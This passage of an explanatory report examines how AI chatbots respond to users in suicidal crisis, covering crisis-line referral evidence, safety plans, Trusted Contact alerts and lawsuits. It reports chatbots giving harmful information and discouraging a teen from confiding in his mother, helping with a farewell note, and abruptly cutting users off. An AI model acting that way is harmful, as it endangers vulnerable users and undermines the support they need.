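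The plan should also be quick to read. In the 2026 pilot trial, users opened their safety plan about 15 times on average and spent about 12 minutes on it in total, or less than a minute per visit.

A plan that Dana writes with a chatbot would lack the follow-up calls that were part of the larger studies. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* (2026), a review of earlier research, concludes that safety plans seem to work better with follow-up and other care than on their own.

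### An hour with Dana

An invented hour shows how a chatbot might combine these techniques. No trial has tested this sequence.

When Dana writes at 1:10, the chatbot replies: "I'm sorry it hurts this much. Have you done anything to hurt yourself tonight, or might you in the next few minutes? If so, please call 911 now. You can also call or text 988, and I can stay here while you do." The reply is short because she may not read a long one. It asks the urgent question right away and gives her a way to reach a person in case she never writes back.

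Dana answers that she hasn't done anything, doesn't want to call, and has what she would use in the room with her. Five minutes have passed. The chatbot writes: "Thank you for telling me. Could you leave it where it is and take your phone to another room? You don't have to decide anything else for the next ten minutes. How likely are you to do that, from 1 to 10?" It doesn't ask what the thing is. Dana says 4 because the kitchen is cold. The chatbot suggests taking a blanket, and she goes.

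At 1:30, twenty minutes in, Dana has splashed water on her face and is breathing more slowly. She writes that her sister would be relieved if she died. "You've lost your job and barely slept for three weeks, and now you feel like a burden to her," the chatbot replies. "I can't know what she's thinking, but feeling like a burden doesn't mean she'd be better off without you. What's a good day you remember with her? And could we ask her to come over, or call 988 together?" The chatbot doesn't claim to know what her sister thinks, because Dana could easily reject that. The memory may give her some hope, and the last question brings the conversation back to people who can do more than a chatbot.

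By 2:10, an hour after her first message, Dana says the urge has dropped from 9 to 4. The chatbot replies: "I'm glad it has eased. It could come back, so let's write four short lines for next time, in your own words. What was the first sign tonight?" She writes:

- *It's starting when:* I add up what I cost people.
- *What helped:* Kitchen, blanket, cold water.
- *Who I'll contact:* My sister, then 988.
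- *Staying safe:* Sleep on the sofa. Ask her to take it away tomorrow.

The chatbot waited until now because writing a plan takes concentration, and Dana had little at ten past one. It then asks whether she will text her sister before she puts the phone down. She may feel that the past hour was all the help she needed, but nobody else knows yet what happened tonight.

If the urge were still at 9 after an hour, the chatbot should tell her plainly that talking to it isn't enough and focus only on helping her reach a person, rather than simply suggesting another ten minutes.

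## When and how to refer to a crisis line

In the invented example, Dana saw the 988 number in the chatbot's first reply and didn't want to call. A referral works only if the person sees the number, decides to use it, reaches a counselor and is helped by the conversation. Most people seem to drop out when deciding whether to call, and researchers know less about that decision than about what happens during calls.

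### From seeing a number to using it

Some people in crisis never see a crisis line number because the software doesn't flag what they wrote. In 2017, Koko, a mental health app where users reply to each other's posts about their problems, ran classifiers on every post. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock report in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* that the classifiers caught 64% of the posts that trained people had labeled as crises.

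A chatbot's language model can give a crisis line number even when its risk classifier flags nothing. Slingshot, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, asked clinicians to review conversations that Ash's classifier had not flagged. MindSite News reported that the clinicians found 80 high-risk conversations and judged Ash's crisis response appropriate in 77. Another language model chose the conversations for review, so it may also have missed some high-risk ones.

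Many people who know about crisis lines don't use them. Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025), in *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, estimated that 2.4% of Americans had used 988 between its launch in July 2022 and the end of 2024. Most people didn't need it, but use is also low among those who might. A survey cited in *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* found that 47% of adults with serious recent distress had heard of 988, but 6% had used it for themselves. In *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*, the odds of saying they would use 988 in a crisis were about half as high for people with suicidal thoughts as for others. Wise (2026), in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?*, wrote that fewer than one in five people in crisis use it.

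None of these figures measures what people do when a hotline number appears on their screen during a crisis. Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, looked for evidence on this in February 2026 and found very little. In his column for MindSite News, he cited a single study of uptake, from Koko. He recalled that roughly a third of users had said they would follow through, but the published figure is 21.8%.

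That study was a randomized trial of 1,580 users whose posts Koko had classified as possible crises. All of them saw a list of crisis services. Half then carried on using the app as usual, while the app asked the other half how likely they were to try the services. Anyone who chose "very likely" could go straight to the services. The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not calling and could tap one to read a short response. Just over half said they only wanted to chat, 42.5% didn't want anyone to call the police, and 30.7% felt their thoughts were too intense.

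Koko sent everyone a follow-up question several hours later. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group that received the extra questions said they had tried one of the services, compared with 39.8% of the group that saw only the list. But 59% of participants never answered. If none of them had used a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%.

The trial has other weaknesses. Koko relied on people's own reports and couldn't check whether they had contacted anyone. About a third of the participants said they weren't in crisis or had posted about someone else. Morris, one of the three researchers, co-founded Koko, which was a for-profit company at the time.

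Even so, 43% of the people who hadn't answered "very likely" later said they had used a service. If Dana refuses to call at 1:15, the chatbot has good reason to offer again at 1:30.

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar approach on the website of 113, the Dutch national crisis line. The study randomly assigned 1,222 visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts and little interest in contacting the line to one of two groups. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counselor. One group then read a message written for that reason, with quotes from counselors and from someone who had sought help, while the other read general advice. Both groups could then click "exit" or "helpline," and the study measured what they did.

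The tailored message did not clearly change how many people clicked through to the crisis line. Of those who finished, 33.1% of the people who read it clicked through, compared with 35.7% of the others. Those who read the message rated themselves as slightly more likely to contact the line later. The most common reason people gave for not contacting the line was that their problems weren't serious enough, although all of them had scored above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts.

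Koko's question may have had more effect than its replies. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to say what was holding them back, so the trial compared only the replies. In Koko's trial, only one group had to think about whether they would use the services, and Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this alone may have changed what people did. The simple choice at the end of the Dutch trial may also have encouraged people to click through to the crisis line. Fewer than 10% of people who take 113's usual self-test go on to its contact page. In the trial, 22% clicked through to the crisis line, even if everyone who left early is counted as not clicking. People who agree to join a study may be more willing to click, so the comparison is only suggestive.

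After Dana says she doesn't want to call, a chatbot can ask what puts her off and then offer a clear choice between calling and texting. If she is afraid the police will come, it can tell her that most calls don't lead to a police visit, but it can't promise that hers won't.

### Answer rates and waiting times

*Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the fullest account of how quickly people reach the 988 crisis line. Its figures cover July 2022 to September 2025.

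| How people contact 988 | Share that counselors answered | Average wait, by month | Time before a national backup center takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 83% in July 2022, 90% in September 2025 | 31 to 39 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Text | 82% to 100%, depending on the month | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Web chat | 70% to 99%, depending on the month | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes | 5 minutes |

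Almost all the other contacts count as abandoned, meaning the connection ended before a counselor answered. In September 2025, this happened to about 46,000 of the 460,000 callers. Some had changed their minds and others had technical problems, but the data don't show how many callers were in each group or how much danger they were in.

Answer rates vary widely by state. Counselors answered 57% of calls from one state that month and all the calls from another. The waiting times in the table start after the person chooses a service from a menu, so someone in Dana's position would wait a little longer than the times shown.

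Responses to texts and chats slowed most in June and July 2024, when many more people than usual contacted the service. Answer rates fell again between June and September 2025 as text volume rose and conversations grew longer. A second GAO report, covered in Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026), also found that waits stayed steady for calls but varied widely for texts and chats. Demand has kept growing, with 15% more contacts in March 2026 than a year earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). Some states have still become faster. In Alabama, the average wait fell from 46 seconds in July 2022 to 17 seconds in June 2026, according to the Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026).

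Many people prefer texting, which has the least predictable wait. In Koko's comparison group, 14.4% said they had used Crisis Text Line, which is separate from 988, and 4.6% said they had called a suicide hotline. In its slowest month, 988 took more than 12 minutes on average to answer a text, whereas most of the Innsbruck patients had acted within ten minutes of deciding. A chatbot should tell Dana that calling is usually fastest. If she will only text, it should warn her that a reply may take several minutes and keep talking with her while she waits. Otherwise she could take the silence as proof that nobody cares.

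Her location and the hour also affect who answers. Some states don't staff local text and chat services overnight, so a text at 1:10 a.m. may go to a national center, where counselors know less about help near her. People who ask for a Spanish-speaking counselor have no backup center, because the national ones work only in English.

Services also open and close. 988's line for LGBTQ+ young people received almost 70,000 contacts in June 2025, its last full month before the government shut it down. It was running again by December 2026, according to KFF's *988’s LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026). A model that recommends services from memory could easily have suggested the line while it was closed or omitted it after it reopened, which is a good reason to use a directory that someone keeps up to date.

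### What crisis lines achieve

In a 2007 study by Madelyn Gould of Columbia University and her colleagues, counselors at eight crisis line centers assessed 1,085 suicidal callers at the beginning and end of their calls. The callers' intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell during the call. Their intent to die at the end of the call best predicted whether they would be suicidal in the following weeks.

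Later studies are hard to combine with this one. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, covers nine studies of phone lines, but some examined the calls themselves and at least one examined what callers did afterwards.

The 2007 study also had no comparison group, which is a serious problem when crises are short. People tend to call when they feel worst, so many would soon have felt better without calling. In the closely spaced phone surveys, severe suicidal desire lasted 1.4 hours on average. If the same is true of callers, and a severe state is equally likely to end at any moment, about 30% of these states would end during a half-hour call even if the counselor did nothing useful.

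Another study by Gould's team, published in 2013, partly addresses this problem. Lifeline centers trained their counselors in a suicide intervention program called ASIST, in random order, and the researchers monitored 1,507 calls. Callers who spoke to an ASIST-trained counselor were more likely to seem less suicidal by the end of the call. Time alone can't explain that difference, so what the counselor does probably matters. But the study doesn't show how callers would have fared without calling.

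The most quoted recent figure comes from interviews with 437 adults two weeks after they called the Lifeline in 2020 and 2021, before it became 988. Of these callers, 88% said that calling had stopped them from killing themselves, according to Psychiatric News' *Majority of Callers Say 988 Lifeline Saved Their Lives* (2025). But *Most Callers Say 988 Suicide And Crisis Lifeline Saved Their Lives* notes that only a little over half said they had been at least somewhat likely to act on their suicidal thoughts, so the 88% can't all have been about to attempt suicide. The figure is better evidence that callers felt helped than of how many deaths the calls prevented. Gould (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, cites a similar result for the Veterans Crisis Line. Nearly 83% of its suicidal callers said the contact had helped stop them, but the researchers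 interviewed only people whom the line had referred for further care and who agreed to talk.

A 2026 analysis compared suicides among Americans aged 15 to 34 with the number projected from earlier trends. In the two and a half years after the 988 Lifeline launched, 35,529 people in this age group died by suicide, 11% fewer than the projected 39,901. Deaths were 18.2% below the projection in the states where answered calls had grown most and 10.6% below it in the states where they had grown least, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026).

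The gap between the states is encouraging, but even states with little growth in calls had far fewer suicide deaths than predicted, so something besides 988 may have lowered deaths everywhere. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Launch of 988 hotline linked with drop in suicide deaths* (2026) notes that the researchers couldn't say 988 was the only cause. An outside expert quoted in Shastri's *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (2026) wanted other researchers to repeat the analysis.

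One call to a crisis line doesn't end the danger. An earlier study by Gould's team, covered in the 2026 review, found that 44% of callers whom counselors referred to mental health care later used it. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* reports on young people in China whom a hotline had rated as high-risk. Of the 1,656 whom researchers could reach again, 16.8% attempted suicide or engaged in other suicidal acts within a year. The callers they lost touch with were more likely to have had high suicidal intent.

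### Three ways to time the referral

No trial has compared a hard stop with the alternatives, but the evidence on each step gives some idea of which people each approach would miss.

**Giving the number and stopping** works as well as anything else if Dana is ready to call, and may be the fastest option. Whether she gets help then depends on whether she decides to call. Between about 16% and 40% of Koko's comparison group used a service, depending on how many of the people who never replied did so, and the group could still use the app after seeing the list. Ending the conversation might push more people to call by leaving them nothing else to do, but it might also leave most of them alone.

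**The chatbot should give the crisis line's number and keep talking.** If Dana wants to call, she can do so right away. If she doesn't, the chatbot can ask why, help her move away from danger and offer the number again. The risk is that she will find the conversation good enough and not call, and nobody has measured how often this happens.

**The chatbot could calm Dana first, then help her connect to a crisis line.** This could suit someone who feels too overwhelmed to speak, as nearly a third of the reluctant Koko users did. After a few minutes of slow breathing, the chatbot could help Dana write an opening line, such as "I'm thinking about suicide and I don't know how to start." It would stay with her while she called and ask whether anyone had answered. But holding back the number until she was calmer could use up the only minutes she had, and she might close the app before seeing it.

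The best order is probably a mixture, much like the one in Dana's invented hour. The chatbot gives the crisis line's number in its first reply and keeps talking. If Dana doesn't call, a few minutes of calming can lead to an assisted call.

Even this would fall short of a warm handoff, because the chatbot could only ask Dana whether she had got through. Insel goes further, proposing that chatbots transfer people directly to crisis services and that human navigators book appointments. The crisis line would have to agree to the transfers and have enough staff to take them. About 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT. If 17% of them are American, the middle of a range that Insel uses, and one in six of those Americans contacted 988 as a result, it would receive roughly 150,000 more contacts a month. It received about 673,000 in September 2025. Waits for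 texts and chats have grown during past surges, and some future surges might be larger, so AI companies that send people to crisis lines have a strong reason to help pay for them.

### Whether abrupt refusals cause harm

Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that a chatbot can hurt someone in crisis by abruptly cutting off the conversation. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm." A chatbot may respond warmly to a user's painful disclosures, perhaps for weeks, until a safety rule makes it switch to a script. The user may then feel rejected or ashamed of having spoken, and may become less willing to ask anyone else for help. In therapy, professional ethics forbid ending treatment suddenly without a transition because it counts as abandonment.

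They propose a gradual transition instead. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis arises. In a crisis, it would acknowledge the user's distress, explain that a safety rule applies and make clear that the user had done nothing wrong. It would then offer a few choices, such as a grounding exercise, a message to a friend or a planned call to a crisis line, and check that the plan suited the user.

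Ni and Yang present this as a hypothesis. Their main example is an anonymous social media post by a user who felt isolated and helpless after a chatbot cut off a conversation. Such posts show that some people find refusals painful, but not how many do or whether a refusal has ever led to a suicide attempt. The comparison with therapy is also imperfect, because a chatbot never had a therapist's duties.

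People who prefer hard stops can reasonably reply that a refusal may hurt mostly because the chatbot has spent weeks acting like a confidant, and that the remedy is then to prevent that attachment, not to prolong it. Hurt feelings are also a smaller harm than a dangerous answer late in a long conversation. Some of the wording suggested in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* would worry them. One line includes the phrase "safe for both of us," which suggests that the chatbot is in danger too, and another invites the user to come back and keep building on the progress the user and chatbot have made together.

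Much of the disagreement is about how a chatbot should refuse, and a company could fix its chatbot's refusals without deciding how long the conversation should last. A chatbot that ends the conversation could still tell Dana that she was right to speak up, that it is stopping because of its own limits, and that a person at 988 can talk with her now. A clinician can check those three sentences in advance.

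### What the Raine case adds

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. In their complaint, they acknowledge that ChatGPT gave him crisis-line information many times, but allege that it continued the conversations, gave him harmful information and at one point discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

That November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms of use, and that he had been at risk for years before he used it.

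The two sides therefore largely agree that the referrals appeared, but disagree about whether they were enough. If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT repeatedly suggested that Adam Raine seek help, and this didn't keep him safe. His family concludes that ChatGPT should have ended the conversations. Someone who favors staying in the conversation could answer that ChatGPT should have asked why he wasn't reaching out, and should never have discouraged him from doing so. Both can agree that a crisis line referral loses its value if the chatbot's next reply undermines it.

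No verdict has settled these questions. By December 2026, 33 lawsuits against OpenAI were proceeding together before Judge Ethan Schulman (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The families generally argue that ChatGPT is a defective product. OpenAI says it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules of product liability. In one of the newer cases, the father of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after his son expressed suicidal thoughts. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced that case and two others in October. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week over a wider range of alleged violations (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

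### What the law requires

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It applies to "companion chatbots," which it defines broadly enough that some general-purpose chatbots may qualify. A company must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis line when they express suicidal thoughts. The company must also publish the protocol, and people injured by a violation can sue.

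New York's similar duty to detect and refer has been in force since November 2025, and the state's attorney general enforces it.

Both laws tie the referral to what the user says, which favors giving the number early. Neither sets a time limit in minutes, specifies whether the chatbot should continue the conversation afterwards, or requires a warm handoff. A company could probably comply by ending the conversation or by offering an hour of support, as long as the chatbot gave the number. From July 2027, companies must also report to California each year how many referral notices they issued, but not how many people used them.

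## Bringing in someone the user knows, or the emergency services

A user who won't call a crisis line may still agree to contact someone they know. Interviews with people who survived a suicide attempt suggest that there is usually someone within reach, and that the hard part is telling that person they are suicidal.

### Contact without disclosure

Deisenhammer and colleagues found that most of their Innsbruck patients had acted within ten minutes of deciding to attempt suicide. Of the 82 patients, 80 (97.6%) said they could have reached someone between their first suicidal thought and the attempt, and 63 (76.8%) did have some contact, mostly by phone and mostly with a partner, relative or friend. They rarely contacted health professionals.

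Only 16 of those 63 patients told the other person that they wished to die, and 25 felt they had given some hint. At least 22 gave no sign. Patients who went from first thought to attempt in ten minutes or less were about as likely to have had contact with someone (74%) as the others (79%).

These figures are a reason to help Dana write to someone now. Many of the patients were already on the phone with someone but didn't say they were thinking about suicide. "Are you awake?" is easy to misread at one in the morning, so a chatbot could help Dana change it to "I'm thinking about suicide. Please call me." It can also suggest reaching out, since some of the people Whiteside's team interviewed said that hadn't crossed their minds.

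But all 82 patients went on to attempt suicide, including the 16 who had told someone. People whose friends talked them out of an attempt never reached the hospital, so we can't tell from the study how often a phone call prevents one. Some calls may have made things worse. When asked what might have stopped them, patients typically gave answers such as not having had an argument. A chatbot should therefore ask Dana who feels safe to talk to tonight, and not assume it is the person Dana is closest to.

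### Why people turn to a chatbot first

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked 53 American adults to describe a time they turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis. Of these, 33% feared that other people would judge them, 32% had no professional or friend available, and 26% didn't want to burden anyone. For 40%, the crisis began with a painful event in a relationship, such as a death, an infidelity or a family fight. One respondent was having problems with their boyfriend, who was also their only support.

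Many of them did something constructive afterwards. About 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One person calmed down enough to phone their regular therapist in the morning. None contacted a helpline, and one person said it was frustrating to be told repeatedly to call one.

The researchers also interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates, and used both sets of answers to develop the idea of "bridge conversations," in which the chatbot would help the user choose one person, work out what to say and practice saying it. They caution that this may not suit someone who needs emergency help immediately.

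The survey is weak evidence for using such conversations with people in an acute suicidal state. Only four of the 53 respondents described active suicidal thoughts when they turned to the chatbot. The 18% who talked to someone were about ten people, and some of them would probably have called a friend anyway. Nearly 80% of respondents were satisfied with the conversation, so people with bad experiences may be missing from the sample.

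*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, supports part of the idea. The survey covered 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for choosing AI over a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62.4%). Only 40.1% said they had no one they trusted to talk to, so at least a fifth of the sample seem to have had someone but held back to avoid burdening or worrying them.

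Survey respondents also reported what their chatbots had done and what they themselves did next. People whose chatbots suggested a friend, relative or peer had higher odds of contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, with a plausible range of 1.34 to 3.49). Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting either professionals or trusted people. Respondents answered from memory in a single survey, so the suggestion may not have caused the contact. For example, a user who often mentions a close friend gives the chatbot more chances to suggest that friend, and might have contacted that friend anyway.

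A chatbot should therefore expect Dana's belief that she burdens her sister to make it hard for her to ask for help. She might find it easier to make a small request, such as asking her sister to stay on the phone for ten minutes.

### When only the chatbot knows

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents had taken her in, and her father, a psychologist who studies depression, had helped her find a therapist. Her parents knew she was anxious, sleeping badly and, later, depressed, but they didn't know she was suicidal, and neither did her best friend or her therapist. Months after her death, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had instructed to act as a therapist named Harry.

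Rottenberg had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. It praised her courage and gave her a six-step list that included seeing a professional, making a safety plan and calling 988. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, thinks the long list was easy to ignore. More seriously, she believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have shown more of her distress to people she knew who could have acted, and "she might be alive today."

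It is also possible that Rottenberg would have told nobody even without ChatGPT. Her mother, Reiley, suggested in an essay quoted in Futurism's *Matter of Life and Death* that Rottenberg may have kept silent for fear that a human therapist would have her committed to a hospital. If so, ChatGPT didn't cause her silence, though it may have made it easier to keep up.

One death can't show which account is right, and the survey evidence is only suggestive. Varadarajan and colleagues found that people whose chatbots acted like therapists were somewhat more likely to use AI in place of human support (a correlation of 0.30). The chatbot's behavior could lead people to withdraw from others, but people who have already withdrawn may also ask a chatbot to act like a therapist, as Rottenberg did.

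ChatGPT could have done more with what Rottenberg had told it. Ursula Whiteside, who read the conversations for NPR, thought that Rottenberg's reluctance to tell her therapist "really warranted an exploration of why." She also thought ChatGPT should have told Rottenberg that many people who felt just as ashamed had eventually found someone they could trust. A chatbot could then help a user write two sentences to read aloud at the next appointment. That is a much smaller step than "seek professional support," which Rottenberg was, in a sense, already doing.

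### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* and the company's launch announcement describe how ChatGPT's optional alerts work, step by step:

1. An adult with a personal account opens the settings and names one other adult. The user must supply an email address and can add a phone number. The feature doesn't work in business or school workspaces, so if Dana writes to ChatGPT from her employer's account, she can't use it.
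2. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation explaining the role. If they don't accept within a week, the invitation expires and the user can choose someone else.
3. Automated systems watch for conversations about suicide that suggest a serious safety concern. When they flag one for review, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person directly.
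4. A small team of trained people reviews the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. It gives the user's name, says that they discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in.

The contact doesn't become responsible for the user's safety. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* describes the contact as one part of a wider network that includes professionals, helplines and emergency services. The alert tells them to call emergency services if they fear for the user's immediate safety.

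An alert sent in the middle of the night may not wake Dana's sister, especially if it comes by email. OpenAI tells users that the feature is not an emergency service and that they should not rely on it alone. The notice in the third step could help sooner if it prompts Dana to phone her sister. It could also frighten Dana into closing the app, and OpenAI has published no figures on how users respond to it.

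### Setting it up before a crisis

In September 2026, NPR reported that ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature was hard to find. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a notice about it, and a colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it during sign-up. When the reporter asked about it in ChatGPT's voice mode, the chatbot replied that she might be thinking of a different app, and acknowledged the feature only after she corrected it. OpenAI said that Trusted Contact didn't yet work in voice mode, and that in typed conversations ChatGPT "may" suggest it to users who seem suicidal and very distressed. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

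Prompting people to add a contact during a crisis is too late to help with that crisis. Dana would have to find the settings, enter her sister's details and wait for her to accept. If her sister is awake to accept, Dana could phone her instead.

The feature makes more sense for the next crisis. In focus groups run by Whiteside's organization, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts and used chatbots wanted to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. This also partly answers the objection to contacting family without permission, because Dana would already have given permission on a calmer day. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, would offer the feature to every user before any emergency, much as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact.

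The feature will still miss many people. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be the most reluctant to sign up. Sophie Rottenberg, who died before the feature existed, would have had to name one of the people she was hiding her thoughts from. Wilcox also told NPR that a user can switch to another account, and that a contact who declines the invitation could add to the user's distress. OpenAI encourages users to talk to the person before inviting them, which should reduce that risk. A user who does so has already told someone, which may do as much good as the alert.

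### Acting without the person's consent

A company could go further and alert a relative the user never chose, or call the emergency services. Crisis lines already make such calls, so their records give some idea of what this involves.

Counselors at 988 must first try to calm the situation and agree on a less invasive plan. They contact emergency services only if a person at imminent risk can't or won't act to stay safe, or has already begun an attempt. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, compiled figures for Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs 988. At the local centers that reported data for 2020 to 2023, counselors sent emergency services on 2.0% of about two million calls. They judged about 66,000 calls to involve imminent risk. They sent emergency services with the caller's agreement in 25.3% of those calls and without it in 24.8%. In another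 8.4%, responders couldn't find the person.

988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters* tells the public that callers consent to over half of these dispatches. In Drapeau's data, which I've combined for local and national backup centers, callers consented to about 53% of dispatches if we exclude people whom responders couldn't find, and about 46% if we include them. Centers record these cases differently, so neither figure is exact. At the local centers, roughly one call in 120 led to a dispatch that the caller hadn't agreed to.

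The best argument for acting without consent is that someone who has already begun an attempt may lose consciousness and die without help. Drapeau describes a study of calls in 2003 and 2004 in which counselors sent help in only 6 of 33 attempts in progress. In 8 cases the caller changed their mind, but in 10 the counselor started no rescue. The findings led the Lifeline to write guidelines for callers at imminent risk. In a 2012 study of eight centers, emergency services went to about 77% of attempts in progress.

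The argument is weaker when a person has expressed intent but hasn't acted. Police may arrive at the home of someone who is frightened and has broken no law, and 988 Lifeline acknowledges that contact with emergency services can be traumatic and dangerous for some people. Mobile crisis teams send mental health workers instead, but Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) points out that they may bring police or call them after arriving. An involuntary hospital stay may keep someone safe for a night, but it carries the lasting harms that Cholbi warns about.

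Far more people fear these outcomes than experience them. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that using 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would have to go to a hospital and 23% that they would end up in jail. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One woman cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to look after him if she were hospitalized. If chatbots began calling the police, people like her would have a reason to stop confiding in chatbots too.

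Participants at highest risk were the least keen on escalation. The researchers asked everyone to rank six possible replies to a suicidal message, then scored how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff to a human over continued conversation. The average score was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among people who had had such thoughts, and +0.07, almost neutral, among those with two or more signs of high risk. This doesn't prove that escalation is wrong for the highest-risk group, since a crisis can distort what a person wants. But escalation may drive away the people it is meant to protect, even if people at low risk find it reassuring.

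Privacy is harder to judge, because people in distress may not weigh it as they usually would. In interviews for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), more than half of the participants worried about data privacy when using chatbots for mental health, but most knew little about the rules, and some assumed medical confidentiality applied. The study describes "emergency privacy trade-offs," in which urgent need outweighs concern about later harm. So Dana's decision to confide in a chatbot at 1:10 a.m. is not consent to whatever the company does with the information. Before any crisis, the company should explain what would lead it to contact someone.

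### How often an alert would be right

Even a company willing to act without consent would have to find the right people. Because suicidal intent is rare among users, most alerts would be wrong. The share that are correct depends on prevalence (how common such intent is), sensitivity (the share of those users whom the system flags) and specificity (the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone):

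correct share = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a system detected 90% of these users and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 12% of its alerts, or one in eight, would be correct.

The table compares this result, per million users, with three ways of improving it. The second row assumes a much more specific classifier. The third adds human reviewers who approve 90% of the correct alerts and reject 90% of the false ones. The fourth returns to the original classifier but applies it only to users who have enrolled a contact, and assumes that 5% of them express suicidal intent in a given week.

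| System | Correct alerts | False alerts | People missed | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1,350 | 9,985 | 150 | 12% |
| Classifier with 99.9% specificity | 1,350 | 999 | 150 | 57% |
| Classifier, then human reviewers | 1,215 | 999 | 285 | 55% |
| Classifier, enrolled users only | 45,000 | 9,500 | 5,000 | 83% |

Human review removes most of the false alerts but nearly doubles the number of people missed. With 800 million weekly users, the first system would flag about nine million people a week, and reviewing them at five minutes each would occupy some 19,000 full-time staff. An opt-in feature has far fewer conversations to review, and its alerts are more likely to be correct if people at higher risk are the ones who enroll.

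A correct alert in this example means only that someone expressed possible planning or intent. Most of those people would not attempt suicide that night, so the share of alerts that prevent an attempt would be much smaller than any figure in the last column.

Texting a user's sister by mistake causes a bad night and an awkward conversation, but sending police to the wrong home 88 times out of 100 would be indefensible. It would also take officers and ambulances away from other people who need them. Wilcox suggests having a trained person join the conversation instead. That person could ask questions the classifier can't and correct many of its mistakes before anyone else is contacted. Some users may not welcome this. When Varadarajan and colleagues offered an immediate connection to a human as one of the six replies, 21.8% of participants ranked it first and 24.8% ranked it last.

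Dana has intent but has not acted, so the chatbot should keep helping her contact someone herself. If she fears that a crisis line would send the police, it can tell her, as OpenAI tells users in its help pages, that the listener will try to work with her before involving emergency services. If she writes that she has already hurt herself, it should ask her to call 911 at once, unlock her door and get her sister or a neighbor on the phone. If she then stops replying, a trained reviewer who knows where she is would have good grounds to send an ambulance without asking her. A company that wants this option has to decide in advance who makes the call, how they would find the user, and how to tell users about it before they need it.

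## How current models respond in tests

In August 2026, the nonprofit Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide outright, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). But a model might urge a user to seek support and, in the same reply, help with a farewell note, even though the note should have been a warning sign.

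A year earlier, the Wroclaw researchers had judged none of their 29 chatbots adequate. They rated 15 marginal and 14 inadequate, and most of the 29 were apps made for mental health support, Scienceline reported. The 2026 tests cover newer models and use more criteria, such as whether a reply offers a way to calm down or names the right service.

The scores measure how closely a reply matches what clinicians think it should contain. None of them measures whether a person was safer. In most of these tests, the user is a script or another language model, so no one's suicidal intent can change.

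### How DistressBench scores a reply

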